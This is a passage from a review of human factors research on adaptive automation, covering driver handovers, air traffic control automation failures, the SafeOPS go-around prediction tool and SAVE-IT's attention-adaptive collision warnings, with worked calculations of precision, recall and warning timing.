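Averaged over the whole drive, cars stayed closest to the centre of the lane in forced mode, because the automation steered almost perfectly for about three quarters of the time. Participants steered for the other 24%, typically 0.71 m from the centre, and 24% of 0.71 m is about 0.17 m, close to the overall figure. The average therefore doesn't show how poorly participants steered when they were in control. Backup mode was better than manual driving on every measure in the table.

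The equipment probably caused some of the poor steering in forced mode. The steering wheel did not turn with the automated steering, so when control returned to the person, the car's steering jumped to match the wheel's position. The warning before the handover lasted only 0.75 seconds. Better hardware might reduce the largest errors, but forced mode would still give control to someone who is looking elsewhere.

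Twenty-two participants preferred backup mode, eight preferred manual driving and one preferred forced mode. Participants also looked away more in backup mode and scored higher on the CD task. This supports the concern that drivers look away more when they have a system as backup. The researchers rewarded fast work on the CD task with points, so drivers in ordinary traffic might behave more cautiously.

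Backup mode was safe in the experiment because the automated steering never failed. If it had failed while participants were changing the CD, they would have been less likely to notice in backup mode than in manual driving.

### Routine performance and performance after failure

Researchers have studied automation failures mainly with fixed automation, which always does the same share of the work. According to *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of experiments found that workload fell and routine performance improved as the degree of automation rose. However, situation awareness got worse, and so did performance when the automation failed and people had to take over.

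Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The usual explanation is that people who do less of a task process less information about it. They may not notice a failure, and when they do, they first have to work out what is happening. Griffiths and colleagues cite exceptions to the effect, and a dispute about whether these problems worsen sharply once automation moves from providing information to choosing or carrying out actions.

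Their own experiment compared automation on either side of that boundary. They trained 204 undergraduates to handle aircraft in a simplified air traffic control simulation and gave each half of the group a different type of automation. Participants worked through three 30-minute scenarios with 30 potential conflicts in total. The more automated system resolved 24 of these by telling one aircraft to climb. The less automated one highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and participants had to decide whether the aircraft would come too close and, if so, act. Both systems missed the same six conflicts.

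The less automated system worked much like a warning display. It highlighted 24 of the 30 conflicts, a recall of 80%. It also highlighted 18 pairs that would come close but pass safely, so its precision was at most 57% (24 of 42). Participants who used it made unnecessary interventions more often than those who used the more automated system.

When the automation missed a conflict, participants with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve it. The groups did not differ significantly in how many such conflicts they caught. Workload was slightly but not significantly lower with more automation (*p* = 0.08). The experiment therefore supports only the part of the lumberjack effect that concerns slow recovery. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure awareness, so they cannot show that reduced awareness caused the delay.

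A simple calculation shows why automation can look good on average and still be dangerous. Let *f* be the share of events that the automation misses, *g* the time it saves on each event it handles, and *d* the extra delay on each event it misses. More automation saves time on average when

(1 − *f*) × *g* > *f* × *d*.

In the experiment, *f* was 20% and *d* was 12.1 seconds, so the more automated system would have to save at least 3 seconds on each conflict it handled. If it missed only one conflict in a thousand, saving about a hundredth of a second on each of the others would be enough. Highly reliable automation therefore almost always does better on average. But a 12-second delay could lead to a collision, while the seconds saved elsewhere only make the controller's job easier. Researchers need to report performance after failures separately, as Cabrall and colleagues did for the periods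 when people were steering.

### Predicting when a takeover will go badly

An adaptive system could reduce the effects of failures if it could detect when an operator was in a poor state to take over. Griffiths and colleagues paused the task every three minutes and asked participants to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. Participants were 1.75 times less likely to resolve the missed conflict when their workload rating before a failure was one point above their own average, and 1.40 times less likely when their fatigue rating was one point above average.

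A one-point rise in trust made participants 1.36 times more likely to resolve the conflict, which is surprising if trust makes people stop checking. They may have learned which conflicts the automation tended to handle. However, in a 2022 experiment by the same group, higher trust slowed people down and workload made no difference. The new experiment did not reproduce the earlier results for trust or fatigue, even though it used the same simulation and similar students. A trigger based on such ratings could therefore fail outside the setting in which it was developed.

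Operators in a real control room cannot stop to fill in ratings, and few would want to wear an EEG cap for a whole shift. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) looked for signs in the data that a control system already records. Their 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering master's students, managed a simulated plant that turns methanol into formaldehyde. They faced three faults. In one, they had to keep the reactor from overheating until 18 minutes after the first alarm, during a flood of other alarms.

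The researchers recorded how quickly participants reacted, how many procedures and plant screens they opened, and how they handled alarms. Using logistic regression and Bayesian networks, two statistical methods for estimating probabilities, they found that some of these measures helped predict whether a participant would bring the plant back under control. The faults were scripted, and the models predicted only how well participants would respond to them. No interface changed in response to the predictions, so the study provides evidence for a possible trigger for adaptation, but not for an adaptive system itself.

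It also compared four fixed kinds of support, with 23 participants in each group. The first group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second had a system that filtered out non-critical alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these and an AI decision-support system. Comparing the last two groups can show what the AI adds to alarm filtering and on-screen procedures, but not whether it would help without them.

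### From fixed automation to automation that comes and goes

The lumberjack effect may not apply to adaptive automation. If adaptive automation keeps operators practised and involved, as its supporters expect, they might recover from a failure faster than people who have watched a fixed system for an hour. Di Flumeri and colleagues hoped for this when they gave drowsy controllers more to do, but they did not test what happened when the automation failed.

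The driving experiment provides the clearest comparison. With automation on 76% of the time, participants showed the lumberjack pattern: they performed better overall but worse when they had to steer. In backup mode, with automation on 22% of the time, they steered better than in manual driving. Cabrall and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the automation returned the car to the centre of the lane before handing over, and partly because people felt more at ease. It could also be because participants in backup mode got control back only after they had looked at the road again. The driver's state at the handover may therefore matter more than the automation switching on and off.

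However, an announced handover is different from a silent failure. In the driving experiment, the system returned control on purpose and a coloured bar announced it. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, the automation missed conflicts without any sign that it had done so. A risk-driven interface could both change its role openly when the estimated danger crosses the threshold and miss a danger without signalling it. Results for announced handovers are weak evidence about silent failures, and none of these experiments tested a silent failure in a system whose level of automation changed.

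The timing of adaptive help could make failures worse. If the association with workload that Griffiths and colleagues found is reliable, operators are least likely to catch a missed conflict when they are busy, which is when a system that takes over tasks at high workload is most likely to be active. But the help also lowers workload, so the two effects may partly cancel out.

An experiment could test this by giving two groups automation for the same total time, one in a single continuous period and the other only when workload or danger was high. The researchers would then make the automation fail without an alarm and compare how long each group took to notice. If the adaptive group noticed no sooner than the other group, that would cast doubt on the expected benefit of keeping operators involved.

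### Short sessions, frequent events and the wrong trigger

The table compares the conditions under which participants used the interfaces.

| Experiment | Participants | Trigger | Test time with each interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 15 amateur drone pilots | Near collision, lost positioning, low battery or manual control | About 5 minutes |
| Hallenberg and Palmgren | 6 Saab employees, 5 with military experience | None; highlighted targets changed every 10 seconds | 3 minutes |
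| Aricò and colleagues | 12 student controllers | High workload in brain signals | 15 minutes |
| Di Flumeri and colleagues | 14 professional controllers | Low vigilance in brain signals | 45 minutes |
| Cabrall and colleagues | 31 people with driving licences | Looking away for 1.5 seconds | About 6 minutes |
| Griffiths and colleagues | 204 undergraduates | None; fixed automation | 90 minutes |

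These sessions are too short for habits to form. People don't lose a manual skill in 45 minutes, and few learn to ignore false alarms in five. Short sessions can also make an adaptive interface look worse than it is, because participants have little time to learn when it changes. For example, the drone pilots were familiar with tablets but not with either of the other displays.

The experiments also contain far more problems than normal work does. Griffiths and colleagues included one automation failure every 15 minutes on average, so participants soon learned they had to check the automation. A controller whose system fails once a year has much less reason to check. The experiments may therefore underestimate how long people take to respond to a rare failure.

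Using students makes large experiments possible, and the basic limits of human attention probably apply to them as well as to professionals. But qualified controllers scan traffic using practised strategies and notice patterns that students would miss. Extra highlighting might help controllers less, and removing familiar information might do more harm. The only experiment with a full group of professional controllers did not measure performance.

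The experiments measured situation awareness least well. None of those with a changing interface tested it by scoring answers to factual questions. Di Flumeri and colleagues displayed questions about the traffic, but used them to keep controllers engaged.

Most of the adaptive triggers also measured the operator's condition. This helps manage workload, but workload and danger do not always rise together. A controller may have little to do when an arriving aircraft is about to abandon its landing, and a workload trigger would leave the display unchanged. A vigilance trigger could respond at the wrong time. If a controller's attention fades just as two aircraft begin to converge, the system that Di Flumeri and colleagues tested would stop resolving conflicts automatically and leave this one to the controller.

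## Predicting go-arounds in the control tower: workshops and a simulation with controllers

SafeOPS, the European project behind the marker that turns from yellow to red, never combined its learned risk model, changing interface and trained operators in one test. The researchers tested the model on recorded flights. In the workshops and a later simulation, they decided beforehand when the marker would change.

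### How a go-around leads to a conflict

Crews go around when their approach is unstable, for example because they are too fast, or when something blocks the runway. They add power, climb and follow a published route called the missed approach procedure, then usually try again.

Conflicts can arise at busy airports where aircraft land and take off on the same runway. Controllers there leave four or five nautical miles between arrivals and let one aircraft take off in between. If the second arrival goes around just as the departing aircraft lifts off, both climb away in the same direction, and the one behind quickly catches up. At Munich, the departure route and the missed approach procedure that SafeOPS studied both go straight ahead and then turn left. Airports cannot always keep such routes apart, because terrain and noise rules limit where aircraft may fly.

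Once both aircraft are in the air, the radar rules require them to be at least 3 nautical miles apart horizontally or 300 metres apart vertically. Controllers can keep them apart by eye in clear weather, but in cloud they depend on the radar screen and a radio call from the crew, which may come late.

In *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support*, Beller, Özer and colleagues point out that earlier research on predicting go-arounds generally assumed that predictions would help controllers. SafeOPS also asked controllers what they would do differently with a prediction.

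### Why false signals must be extremely rare

The model's precision of about 90% at the airport that Humm and Abate call Airport 1 depends on an extremely low rate of false signals, about 2 in every 10,000 landings. Let *b* be the share of approaches that end in a go-around, *r* the recall, and *f* the share of landings that the model wrongly flags. Then

precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

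The table keeps the go-around rate and the recall the same and changes only *f*.

| Landings wrongly flagged | Correct signals per 10,000 approaches | False signals per 10,000 approaches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (Airport 1) | 15 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.1% | 15 | 10 | 60% |
| 1% | 15 | 100 | 13% |

A model that wrongly flags only 1% of landings would still give about seven false signals in every eight, because landings outnumber go-arounds by 285 to 1.

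Humm and Abate confuse false signals with misses when they write that for every eight correctly labelled go-arounds, one approach labelled as a landing will go around. Eight to one is roughly the ratio of correct to false signals. Their tables imply that for every eight go-arounds the model catches, it misses about 11 at Airport 1 and 29 at Airport 2. A controller who believed the sentence would trust a yellow marker far too much.

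### Early signals miss most go-arounds

*Impact Evaluation of the Developed Decision Support Concept* (Beller, Kurth and colleagues, 2022) later reported new results from the project for both airports, at several distances from the runway. At Airport 1, recall at 4 nautical miles was only 25%, so the earlier 43% may have been too optimistic.

Airport 2 is Munich, where the data covered 227,044 approaches and 646 go-arounds over nearly two years, or about one go-around a day. The times in the table assume an approach speed of 135 knots and a go-around that begins 0.9 nautical miles from the runway, as in the project's simulation.

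| Distance from runway (nautical miles) | Time before the go-around begins | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 seconds | 34% | 88% |
| 4 | 83 seconds | 21% | 87% |
| 6 | 136 seconds | 8% | 91% |
| 8 | 189 seconds | 5% | 70% |

Recall probably falls with distance because many of the problems that make a crew go around have not yet appeared at 6 or 8 miles. Precision stays near 90% as far out as 6 miles because the project team tuned the model to avoid false signals, which controllers had said they disliked. This tuning also made the model miss more go-arounds.

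The precision figures are uncertain because they may be based on few signals. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 129 go-arounds, a fifth of the 646. If the test set was that size, the model correctly predicted 44 of them at 2 miles, 27 at 4 miles and 10 at 6 miles. The 91% precision at 6 miles would then come from only 11 signals, 10 of them correct, and the true precision could be anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%.

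### What controllers did with the signals

Five controllers took part in the simulation in 2022. It had two simulated aircraft and an imitation radar screen, and could run on an office laptop. Each controller watched the screen and gave instructions to another person, who steered the aircraft.

The arriving aircraft started 7 miles from the runway, in cloud, while another aircraft waited to depart. In the go-around runs, the arriving aircraft broke off its approach 0.9 miles from the runway. The controllers had chosen this point because the two aircraft would then be flying at about the same speed, which brings them closest together. The table gives the results from the later paper by Beller and colleagues.

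| Run | Smallest distance between aircraft | Controller's actions | Arrival lands | Departure uses its gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-around, no signal | 3,579 m | 6 | No | Yes |
| Correct signal at 2 miles | 3,837 m | 6 | No | Yes |
| Correct signal at 4 miles | 4,514 m | 4 | No | Yes |
| Correct signal at 6 miles | 5,482 m | 5 | No | No |
| Landing, no signal | Does not apply | 3 | Yes | Yes |
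| False signal at 2 miles | Does not apply | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| False signal at 4 miles | 4,514 m | 4 | No | Yes |
| False signal at 6 miles | Does not apply | 3 | Yes | No |

Without a signal, the controller cleared the departing aircraft for take-off when the arriving aircraft was 2.7 miles from the runway. After the go-around began, the controller had to turn the arriving aircraft away, keep the departing one straight ahead and tell the next sector's controller about both changes. The aircraft came within 1.93 miles of each other at similar heights, which is closer than the rules allow.

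A signal at 2 miles appeared about 19 seconds after the take-off clearance, so controllers handled the go-around as they would have without it. Beller and colleagues attribute the extra 258 metres to imprecision in the experiment.

At 4 miles, the departing aircraft was already on the runway but did not yet have permission to take off. Controllers held it there, told the arriving aircraft to go around because the runway was blocked, and let the departing aircraft take off only after the arriving one had turned away. The two aircraft stayed more than 1,000 metres apart vertically, compared with as little as 48 metres without a signal, a much clearer improvement than the increase in overall distance. The 2022 project report counts the controller's actions differently, with a fall from nine to seven instead of from six to four, but both counts show two fewer actions.

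At 6 miles, controllers could keep the departing aircraft off the runway. They cleared the arriving aircraft to land, and if it went around, no other aircraft was climbing ahead of it. But the departing aircraft lost its gap whether or not the signal was correct.

SafeOPS did not test a signal at 3 miles. Such a signal would probably catch more go-arounds than one at 4 miles, but it would come only about eight seconds before the usual take-off clearance.

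The distances come from one set of speeds, weights and routes, so they could be quite different under other conditions. The controllers also knew in advance whether the aircraft would go around. The simulation therefore shows which tactics they considered sensible, but not how quickly they would notice an unexpected red marker or whether they would believe it.

### How often a signal would help

The simulated situation is uncommon. Controllers estimated that conditions at Munich require them to rely on radar separation 20–25% of the time. They said that in clear weather they would work as they do today and use the signal only for awareness. With one go-around a day and a recall of 21% at 4 miles, a correct signal would appear in cloud about 17 times a year.

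At a precision of 87%, controllers would also see two or three false signals a year in cloud, each of which could lead to a needless go-around. That seems acceptable in exchange for 17 useful warnings. But if the model wrongly flagged 1% of landings, controllers would see nearly 300 false signals a year in cloud.

Both the benefits and the costs would be smaller in practice, because the signal changes little when traffic is light or the two routes don't conflict. But go-arounds may be more common in bad weather than this estimate assumes. Beller and colleagues recommend estimating the cost of lost capacity next, so that airports can compare it with the gain in safety.

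### Predictions that make themselves true

When the signal came at 4 miles, the simulated aircraft followed the same paths whether the signal was correct or false. In both cases the marker turned red, the controller ordered a go-around and the aircraft climbed away. Both signals would appear correct in a log of signals and outcomes, although the aircraft in the false case would otherwise have landed.

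This is a self-fulfilling prediction, which comes true because someone acts on it. In the project report, Beller and colleagues acknowledge that classifying a signal as true or false afterwards is "not trivial", because the controller has acted on it. They say it would take a detailed investigation of each case.

A short calculation shows how misleading the log could be. Let *q* be the share of signals that would have come true anyway, and *a* the share of signals after which the controller orders a go-around. If controllers cannot tell correct signals from false ones, then

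precision in the log = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *q*.

| True precision | In the log, if controllers order a go-around after half of signals | In the log, if they do so after every signal |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 94% | 100% |
| 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 13% | 57% | 100% |

If controllers respond to every signal in this way, the log cannot be used to measure the model's true precision, and it could show a perfect record for years while the model got worse.

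Recall calculated from the log would also be too high. Suppose a model at Munich catches 21% of go-arounds but also flags 1% of landings. In 10,000 approaches, it would flag 6 real go-arounds and 100 aircraft that were going to land. If controllers sent all 106 around, the log would contain 128 go-arounds, including the 22 that the model missed. Recall would appear to be about 82%.

Retraining the model on this log would reinforce the error, because the model would learn that approaches like those 100 end in go-arounds. Excluding every controller-ordered go-around would not solve the problem, because it would also remove the real ones that the model had correctly predicted.

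Signals at 6 miles are easier to check, because the controller still clears the aircraft to land and the crew decide what to do. But here a prediction can also prevent the go-around it predicts. The model's inputs include how quickly the arriving aircraft is closing on the one in front. If the model flags an approach because the gap is shrinking, and the controller responds by keeping the next departure off the runway, the arriving aircraft may land normally. The useful warning would then appear in the log as a false signal.

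An airport could avoid both problems by running the model for a while without showing its predictions to controllers. It could then check the predictions against the crews' decisions. Once the system was in use, the airport could make the same check by hiding a small random sample of signals, but controllers would miss some useful warnings.

### What controllers wanted on the screen

Before the simulation, Humm and Abate reported on eleven workshops held between July 2021 and February 2022, in which researchers interviewed nine controllers. The controllers first went through each step of handling an arrival and a departure. They then watched animations of the changing marker and went through the steps again as if they had the tool. Finally, they answered questions about the display.

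The researchers asked controllers to imagine one go-around prediction that was almost certain and another with a probability of 50% or less. Controllers said they would usually hold the departure in both cases, because safety comes before capacity. In good weather, and with aircraft in the same wake-turbulence category, they might let the departure go ahead and watch closely, especially if the probability was low.

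If controllers respond to a 50% prediction much as they do to a 95% one, showing the less likely go-arounds would needlessly delay many departures. Six of the nine controllers preferred a simple warning to a percentage, with the warning appearing only above a set probability, typically 90% or higher. According to the threshold formula, a 90% threshold makes sense only if a needless warning does nine times as much harm as a missed go-around. Yet some controllers said it was "not a real problem" if an aircraft landed after the tool had predicted a go-around.

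These views are easier to reconcile if controllers were comparing the tool with how they work now. Every go-around is a surprise today, so a missed prediction would leave them no worse off, but frequent false signals would be a new nuisance. Seven of the nine said how often they used the tool would depend on its reliability.

All nine controllers accepted a change of colour as the signal. Seven considered orange or magenta clear enough, but two thought magenta might be distracting. Several advised against red, which they associate with actual emergencies. Two noticed that magenta already marks first contact with an aircraft on their electronic flight strips, and two others said orange would match the existing conflict alerts.

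Humm and Abate recommend adding a second cue, such as the letters "GA", so that the meaning does not depend on colour alone. Any added text needs its own line, because four controllers worried that a number beside the call sign could be mistaken for part of it.

Controllers disagreed about whether the display should explain its predictions. Two wanted it to show the cause, but four said they would have no time to process that information. Seven wanted details such as the weather to appear only on request.

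All nine wanted the signal as early as possible, ideally when the aircraft was still 8 to 10 miles out, and said that 4 miles was close to the limit for changing their plans. Humm and Abate nevertheless recommend prioritizing accuracy over early warning. The simulation shows a limit to this advice, since the 2-mile signals had the best recall but did not change what controllers did.

It is less clear what the display should do when a prediction changes. Humm and Abate advise keeping critical information on the display until the controller removes it, but some controllers wanted the display to update instantly. If the estimate fell below the threshold at 3 miles, an instant update would turn the marker yellow again, perhaps after the controller had already told the aircraft to go around.

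These answers are opinions about an animation. The interviews were open discussions, so not every controller answered the same questions, and some changed their minds as they talked.

### Missed go-arounds and changing habits

The Munich model misses 79% of go-arounds at 4 miles. The researchers did not simulate these misses because they assumed that a go-around the model missed would be the same as one today. All nine controllers in the workshops expected this too.

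The assumption holds only while controllers keep watching aircraft with yellow markers. Beller and colleagues warn in the 2022 report that controllers must not use the absence of a signal to decide whether an aircraft may enter the runway or take off. They add that only long-term studies could show whether controllers misuse the tool in this way or lose skill.

The project's risk analysis also found that controllers might trust a prediction too much, and that they might cancel a take-off after the aircraft has begun to roll, which makes the aircraft more likely to run off the runway. The analysis rated both problems as highly unlikely, but the simulation did not test either.

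The researchers also did not measure situation awareness or trust. Controllers said they expected even a 2-mile signal to make them more aware of the situation, but the researchers did not test this. Fewer actions may leave controllers more time to follow the traffic, but the number of actions does not show whether they use that time to do so.

Beller and colleagues planned a second study in which software would carry out the controllers' tactics under many conditions. It would use subset simulation, which estimates the probability of very rare failures without simulating every ordinary flight. The study could show whether the extra distance between aircraft persists at other speeds, weights and go-around points. Beller and colleagues say that studying the controllers' own behaviour would require a more realistic simulator and a larger group of controllers.

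## Collision warnings that adapt to the driver: simulator and road trials

The SafeOPS marker was meant to change colour at the same estimate whether or not the controller was looking at the screen. Some collision warnings in cars also depend on the driver's attention. The car estimates the threat from speed and distance, and a camera checks whether the driver is facing the road. The warning comes earlier if the driver is looking away, and later or not at all if the driver is looking ahead.

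Smith, Witt and Bakowski (2008) explain in *SAVE-IT Summary and Benefits Estimation* that a warning with fixed timing is always a compromise. In simulators, distracted drivers often take more than three seconds to brake for an unexpected event. But a system that always allowed three seconds would warn attentive drivers so often that they would stop believing it. Attentive drivers may also need the warning less. In 11 of the 15 crashes into a vehicle ahead that the American 100-Car Study recorded, the driver was looking away just before or as the trouble began.

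The US research programme SAVE-IT ran from 2003 to 2008. The government paid about $3 million, and the car-parts maker Delphi, which developed the system, added about $2.4 million. The warnings changed automatically and the participants were ordinary drivers, but the system calculated danger with a fixed formula instead of a learned model.

### How the car times a warning

The SAVE-IT prototype was a Buick with two warning systems. One used radar to detect a likely collision with the vehicle ahead, and the other used a camera to detect when the car crossed a lane marking. A second camera, on the steering column, tracked whether the driver's head was turned left or right. It did not track the eyes, because affordable equipment could not do so reliably.

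The adaptive version gave a lane warning only if the driver's head had been turned away throughout the previous two seconds.

The forward warning was based on the gap at which a driver who braked at about 0.5 g (4.9 metres per second squared) after an assumed reaction time would only just avoid a collision. *On-Road Evaluation of the SAVE-IT Vehicle Prototype* (LeBlanc, Eby and colleagues, 2008) gives this reaction time as 2.6 seconds in the fixed version. The adaptive version assumed 0.6 seconds for a driver facing forward and 1.6 seconds for one who had just turned away, rising to 3.6 seconds after about two seconds in that position. Smith and colleagues give each reaction time as 0.1 seconds shorter.

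If the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed, *v* is the closing speed, *T* the assumed reaction time and *a* the braking rate, then

warning gap = *v* × *T* + *v*² / (2 × *a*).

Suppose a car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) is catching up with a van at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The closing speed is 10 metres per second, so the car needs a gap of about 10 metres for braking plus 10 metres for each second of the driver's reaction time.

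| Driver | Assumed reaction time | Gap at warning | Time left before impact without braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing forward, adaptive version | 0.6 s | 16 m | 1.6 s |
| Just turned away, adaptive version | 1.6 s | 26 m | 2.6 s |
| Any driver, fixed version | 2.6 s | 36 m | 3.6 s |
| Turned away for over 2 s, adaptive version | 3.6 s | 46 m | 4.6 s |

The adaptive version warns distracted drivers one second earlier than the fixed version does, and attentive drivers two seconds later. Attentive drivers usually brake or change lanes within those two seconds and so don't hear the warning.

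### Earlier warnings for distracted drivers

In a simulator experiment by Smith and colleagues, collision warnings clearly helped distracted drivers but did little for attentive ones. This supports withholding warnings from attentive drivers, provided the car can identify them, but the experiment did not test whether it could.

In another experiment, all the drivers were distracted, and some received the warning one second earlier than the others. Those who received the earlier warning braked 0.85 seconds sooner. Two of the ten drivers with the usual timing crashed and none with the earlier timing did, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

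A larger simulator evaluation produced few clear results. Participants encountered several unfamiliar systems in three ten-minute drives, and Smith and colleagues think this made the participants' responses too variable to compare.

LeBlanc and colleagues tested the prototype on a track with 26 drivers. While each driver entered an address into the navigation system, the vehicle ahead braked suddenly. It was towing a light trailer that looked like the back of a car, to make a collision less dangerous. Each driver did this twice, once with each version of the warning.

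In 20 of the 52 trials, drivers looked up and braked before any warning, and in five more they were already looking ahead when it came. In the other 27, drivers with the adaptive version braked on average 0.9 seconds sooner after the vehicle ahead started to slow.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the adaptive version gave inattentive drivers more time to respond. LeBlanc and colleagues, who ran the test, found only weak evidence of this. There was no significant difference across all 52 trials, or among the seven drivers surprised by the braking both times. Leaving out the other trials may also have exaggerated the difference. When a warning comes later, only the drivers who have looked away longest are still unaware of the danger, and they would be slow to brake in any case.

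### Fewer warnings on the road

Twelve of the track drivers later drove a route of about 85 miles on public roads in Michigan, once with fixed and once with adaptive warnings. Half used the adaptive warnings first. One driver could not finish the adaptive drive because of a problem with the car. In an earlier test in Indiana, 14 Delphi employees who did not work on related projects tried the forward warnings, and another 14 tried the lane warnings.

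| Road test | Type of warning | Fixed, per 100 miles | Adaptive, per 100 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Lane departure | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Michigan | Forward collision | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Indiana | Lane departure | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Indiana | Forward collision | 7.5 | 2.2 |

In Michigan, all 11 drivers who finished both drives had fewer lane warnings in adaptive mode, and nine had fewer forward warnings. Traffic could have differed between the drives, but the car's own data provide a better comparison for forward warnings. During the adaptive drives, the fixed version would have given 71 forward warnings. The adaptive version withheld 53 of these and added five, so the drivers received 23.

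The reduction would probably be smaller in a production car. The designers had set the fixed forward warning to come unusually early so that drivers would get enough warnings on a short trip. In an earlier US field test, a system with later timing gave about 0.6 comparable warnings per 100 miles, a tenth of the rate in Michigan.

The adaptive version mostly removed the less useful forward warnings. Warnings about vehicles in neighbouring lanes fell by 80%, and those in which one of the vehicles was turning or changing lanes fell by 77%. Warnings in which both vehicles stayed in the same lane fell by only 22%, so their share of forward warnings rose from about a third to about two thirds.

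The remaining lane warnings were less useful. All ten in adaptive mode went to drivers who were watching the road. In eight cases, the camera had missed a moment when the driver faced forward. In the other two, the driver's head was turned towards a mirror, but their eyes kept returning to the road. The five added forward warnings had similar causes, and all came as drivers checked for a gap before changing lanes.

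The adaptive version gave far fewer warnings in the drives, but the drives covered too few miles to show whether it prevents crashes. Smith and colleagues put the US rate at two police-reported collisions per million miles, so about 0.004 collisions would be expected in the 1,993 miles driven in Michigan.

### What drivers thought

The Indiana drivers preferred the adaptive version by 10 to 3 for forward warnings, with one unsure, and by 12 to 2 for lane warnings. Their most common reason was that it gave fewer warnings. In Michigan, two drivers preferred the adaptive version, two preferred the fixed one, six wanted both, and one wanted to switch between them.

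The way the researchers asked the question may explain part of this difference. The Indiana drivers had to choose one version, while the Michigan drivers could choose both. Just before they answered, the Michigan drivers also heard that the adaptive version might withhold a warning if they were drowsy or not paying attention but still facing forward.

LeBlanc and colleagues made about 40 comparisons of drivers' opinions of the adaptive and fixed versions. Six significantly favoured the adaptive version, one the fixed version, and the rest were inconclusive. If drivers found both versions equally acceptable, about two of 40 independent comparisons would be significant by chance.

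Some of these results for the lane warnings are hard to interpret because a rating of zero on either scale meant that the driver had received no warning. Drivers rated the adaptive version as less annoying (1.09 compared with 2.25) but also said that it gave appropriate warnings less often (2.36 compared with 4.25). Six of the 11 drivers received no lane warnings in adaptive mode, and any who answered zero lowered both adaptive averages.

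After driving on the track, where they experienced mostly staged events, drivers were keener to have the adaptive forward warning in their next car. The difference was not significant after the road drives. Smith and colleagues present the preference as a result from the road, but LeBlanc and colleagues show that the ratings came from the track.

### Blocking features when driving gets harder

SAVE-IT also tested an interface that changed with the car's estimate of how demanding driving was. As the estimate rose, the screen marked some features in amber as inadvisable and greyed out others. At high demand, for example, the driver could not use the screen to dial a phone number.

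The researchers first tried to estimate demand from crash statistics, but this did not seem feasible, so they had ten people watch 100 short driving videos and rate how much attention each situation needed. They then derived a formula that predicted these ratings from data such as speed, braking, lane width and the distance to other vehicles, with a correlation of 0.79. Of everything in SAVE-IT, this formula came closest to a learned risk model, although it was fitted to people's ratings rather than to accident data.

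The Michigan drivers broadly agreed with the system's decisions. As demand rose, they rated dialling, tuning the radio and entering a destination as less safe. But in 37% of their ratings at high demand, they described dialling as safe or at least not unsafe, so some drivers would probably resent the block. They could also pick up their own phones, which the car did not control. Smith and colleagues mention that a European programme, AIDE, brought device manufacturers together to work on this problem.

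In a simulator, drivers who were blocked from doing a visually distracting task had a minimum time to collision 1.87 seconds longer than drivers who could do it. Advising drivers against the task, without blocking it, had no measurable benefit.

Simplicity also mattered. The programme gave up its more elaborate ways of combining data, partly because drivers did not tolerate features with hidden assumptions.

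### When the car misjudges the driver

The main danger of adaptive warnings is that the car may treat an inattentive driver as attentive. The driver then loses a warning that a fixed system would have given.

In the example with the van, suppose the driver is facing forward but thinking about something else, and needs 2.6 seconds to react. The fixed version warns at 36 metres, and the driver just avoids the van. The adaptive version warns at 16 metres, 1.6 seconds before impact, so the car hits the van at a closing speed of 36 km/h before the driver brakes.

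The prototype could misjudge drivers in several ways. Its camera measured only whether the head was turned to the side, so a driver looking down at a phone could count as facing forward. It also could not detect mental distraction. Smith and colleagues report that such distraction had little effect on responses to completely unexpected braking, but a substantial effect when there were clues, such as a vehicle cutting in. A drowsy driver might face forward while drifting out of the lane. LeBlanc and colleagues showed participants a staged video in which this happened and the system withheld the lane warning. They say the design needs a separate drowsiness detector.

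Researchers reviewed all 53 forward warnings that the system withheld in Michigan and judged that the driver was attentive each time. But in one case, the driver often looked away from a slowing vehicle ahead while searching for a gap in the next lane. Nothing went wrong, but he would have been vulnerable if the vehicle had braked harder.

The researchers also applied the rules to warnings from earlier field tests. None of the 236 lane warnings came after the driver's head had been turned away for a full two seconds, so with perfect head tracking the adaptive version would have withheld them all. Because none involved an obviously dangerous drift, withholding them would have spared drivers some annoyance, but this is little evidence of how the rule would work in a real emergency.

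The results for forward warnings are more worrying. Analysts had identified 30 warnings that might have been useful to the driver. The adaptive version would probably have delayed 16 of these and given one earlier, while its effect on the other 13 was unclear. A second review found that only eight of the 30 clearly met the researchers' standard for a useful warning, and the adaptive version might have delayed four of those eight.

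Few if any of these events would have ended in a crash. American drivers rear-end another vehicle about once in 117 years of driving, and the 30 warnings came from about eight years of driving. The delays are also measured against SAVE-IT's fixed version, which warned unusually early. Even so, the events show that a driver can face forward shortly before a warning and still benefit from it.

LeBlanc and colleagues suggest starting from a fairly late warning and using the camera only to make it earlier. If the car wrongly judges a driver to be attentive, the driver still gets the warning at the standard time. But attentive drivers would receive as many warnings as from an ordinary late system, so designers would give up some of the reduction in warnings that the Indiana drivers liked.

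A fixed warning can also fail to reach a driver who has switched it off. *Towards the Adaptation of Warning Driver Assistance* (Reinmüller, 2019) reports that nearly a third of drivers in a US field test would have switched off the forward warning if they could. If a third of drivers switched off a fixed system and none switched off an adaptive one, the adaptive system would warn more inattentive drivers overall as long as it misjudged fewer than a third of them as attentive. But some drivers who would have left the fixed system on would be worse off.

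### Drivers who know that warnings adapt

Drivers may take more risks when they know a system will help them. In the experiment by Cabrall and colleagues, for example, participants looked away more. Researchers call this behavioural adaptation, and it can reduce a safety system's benefit.

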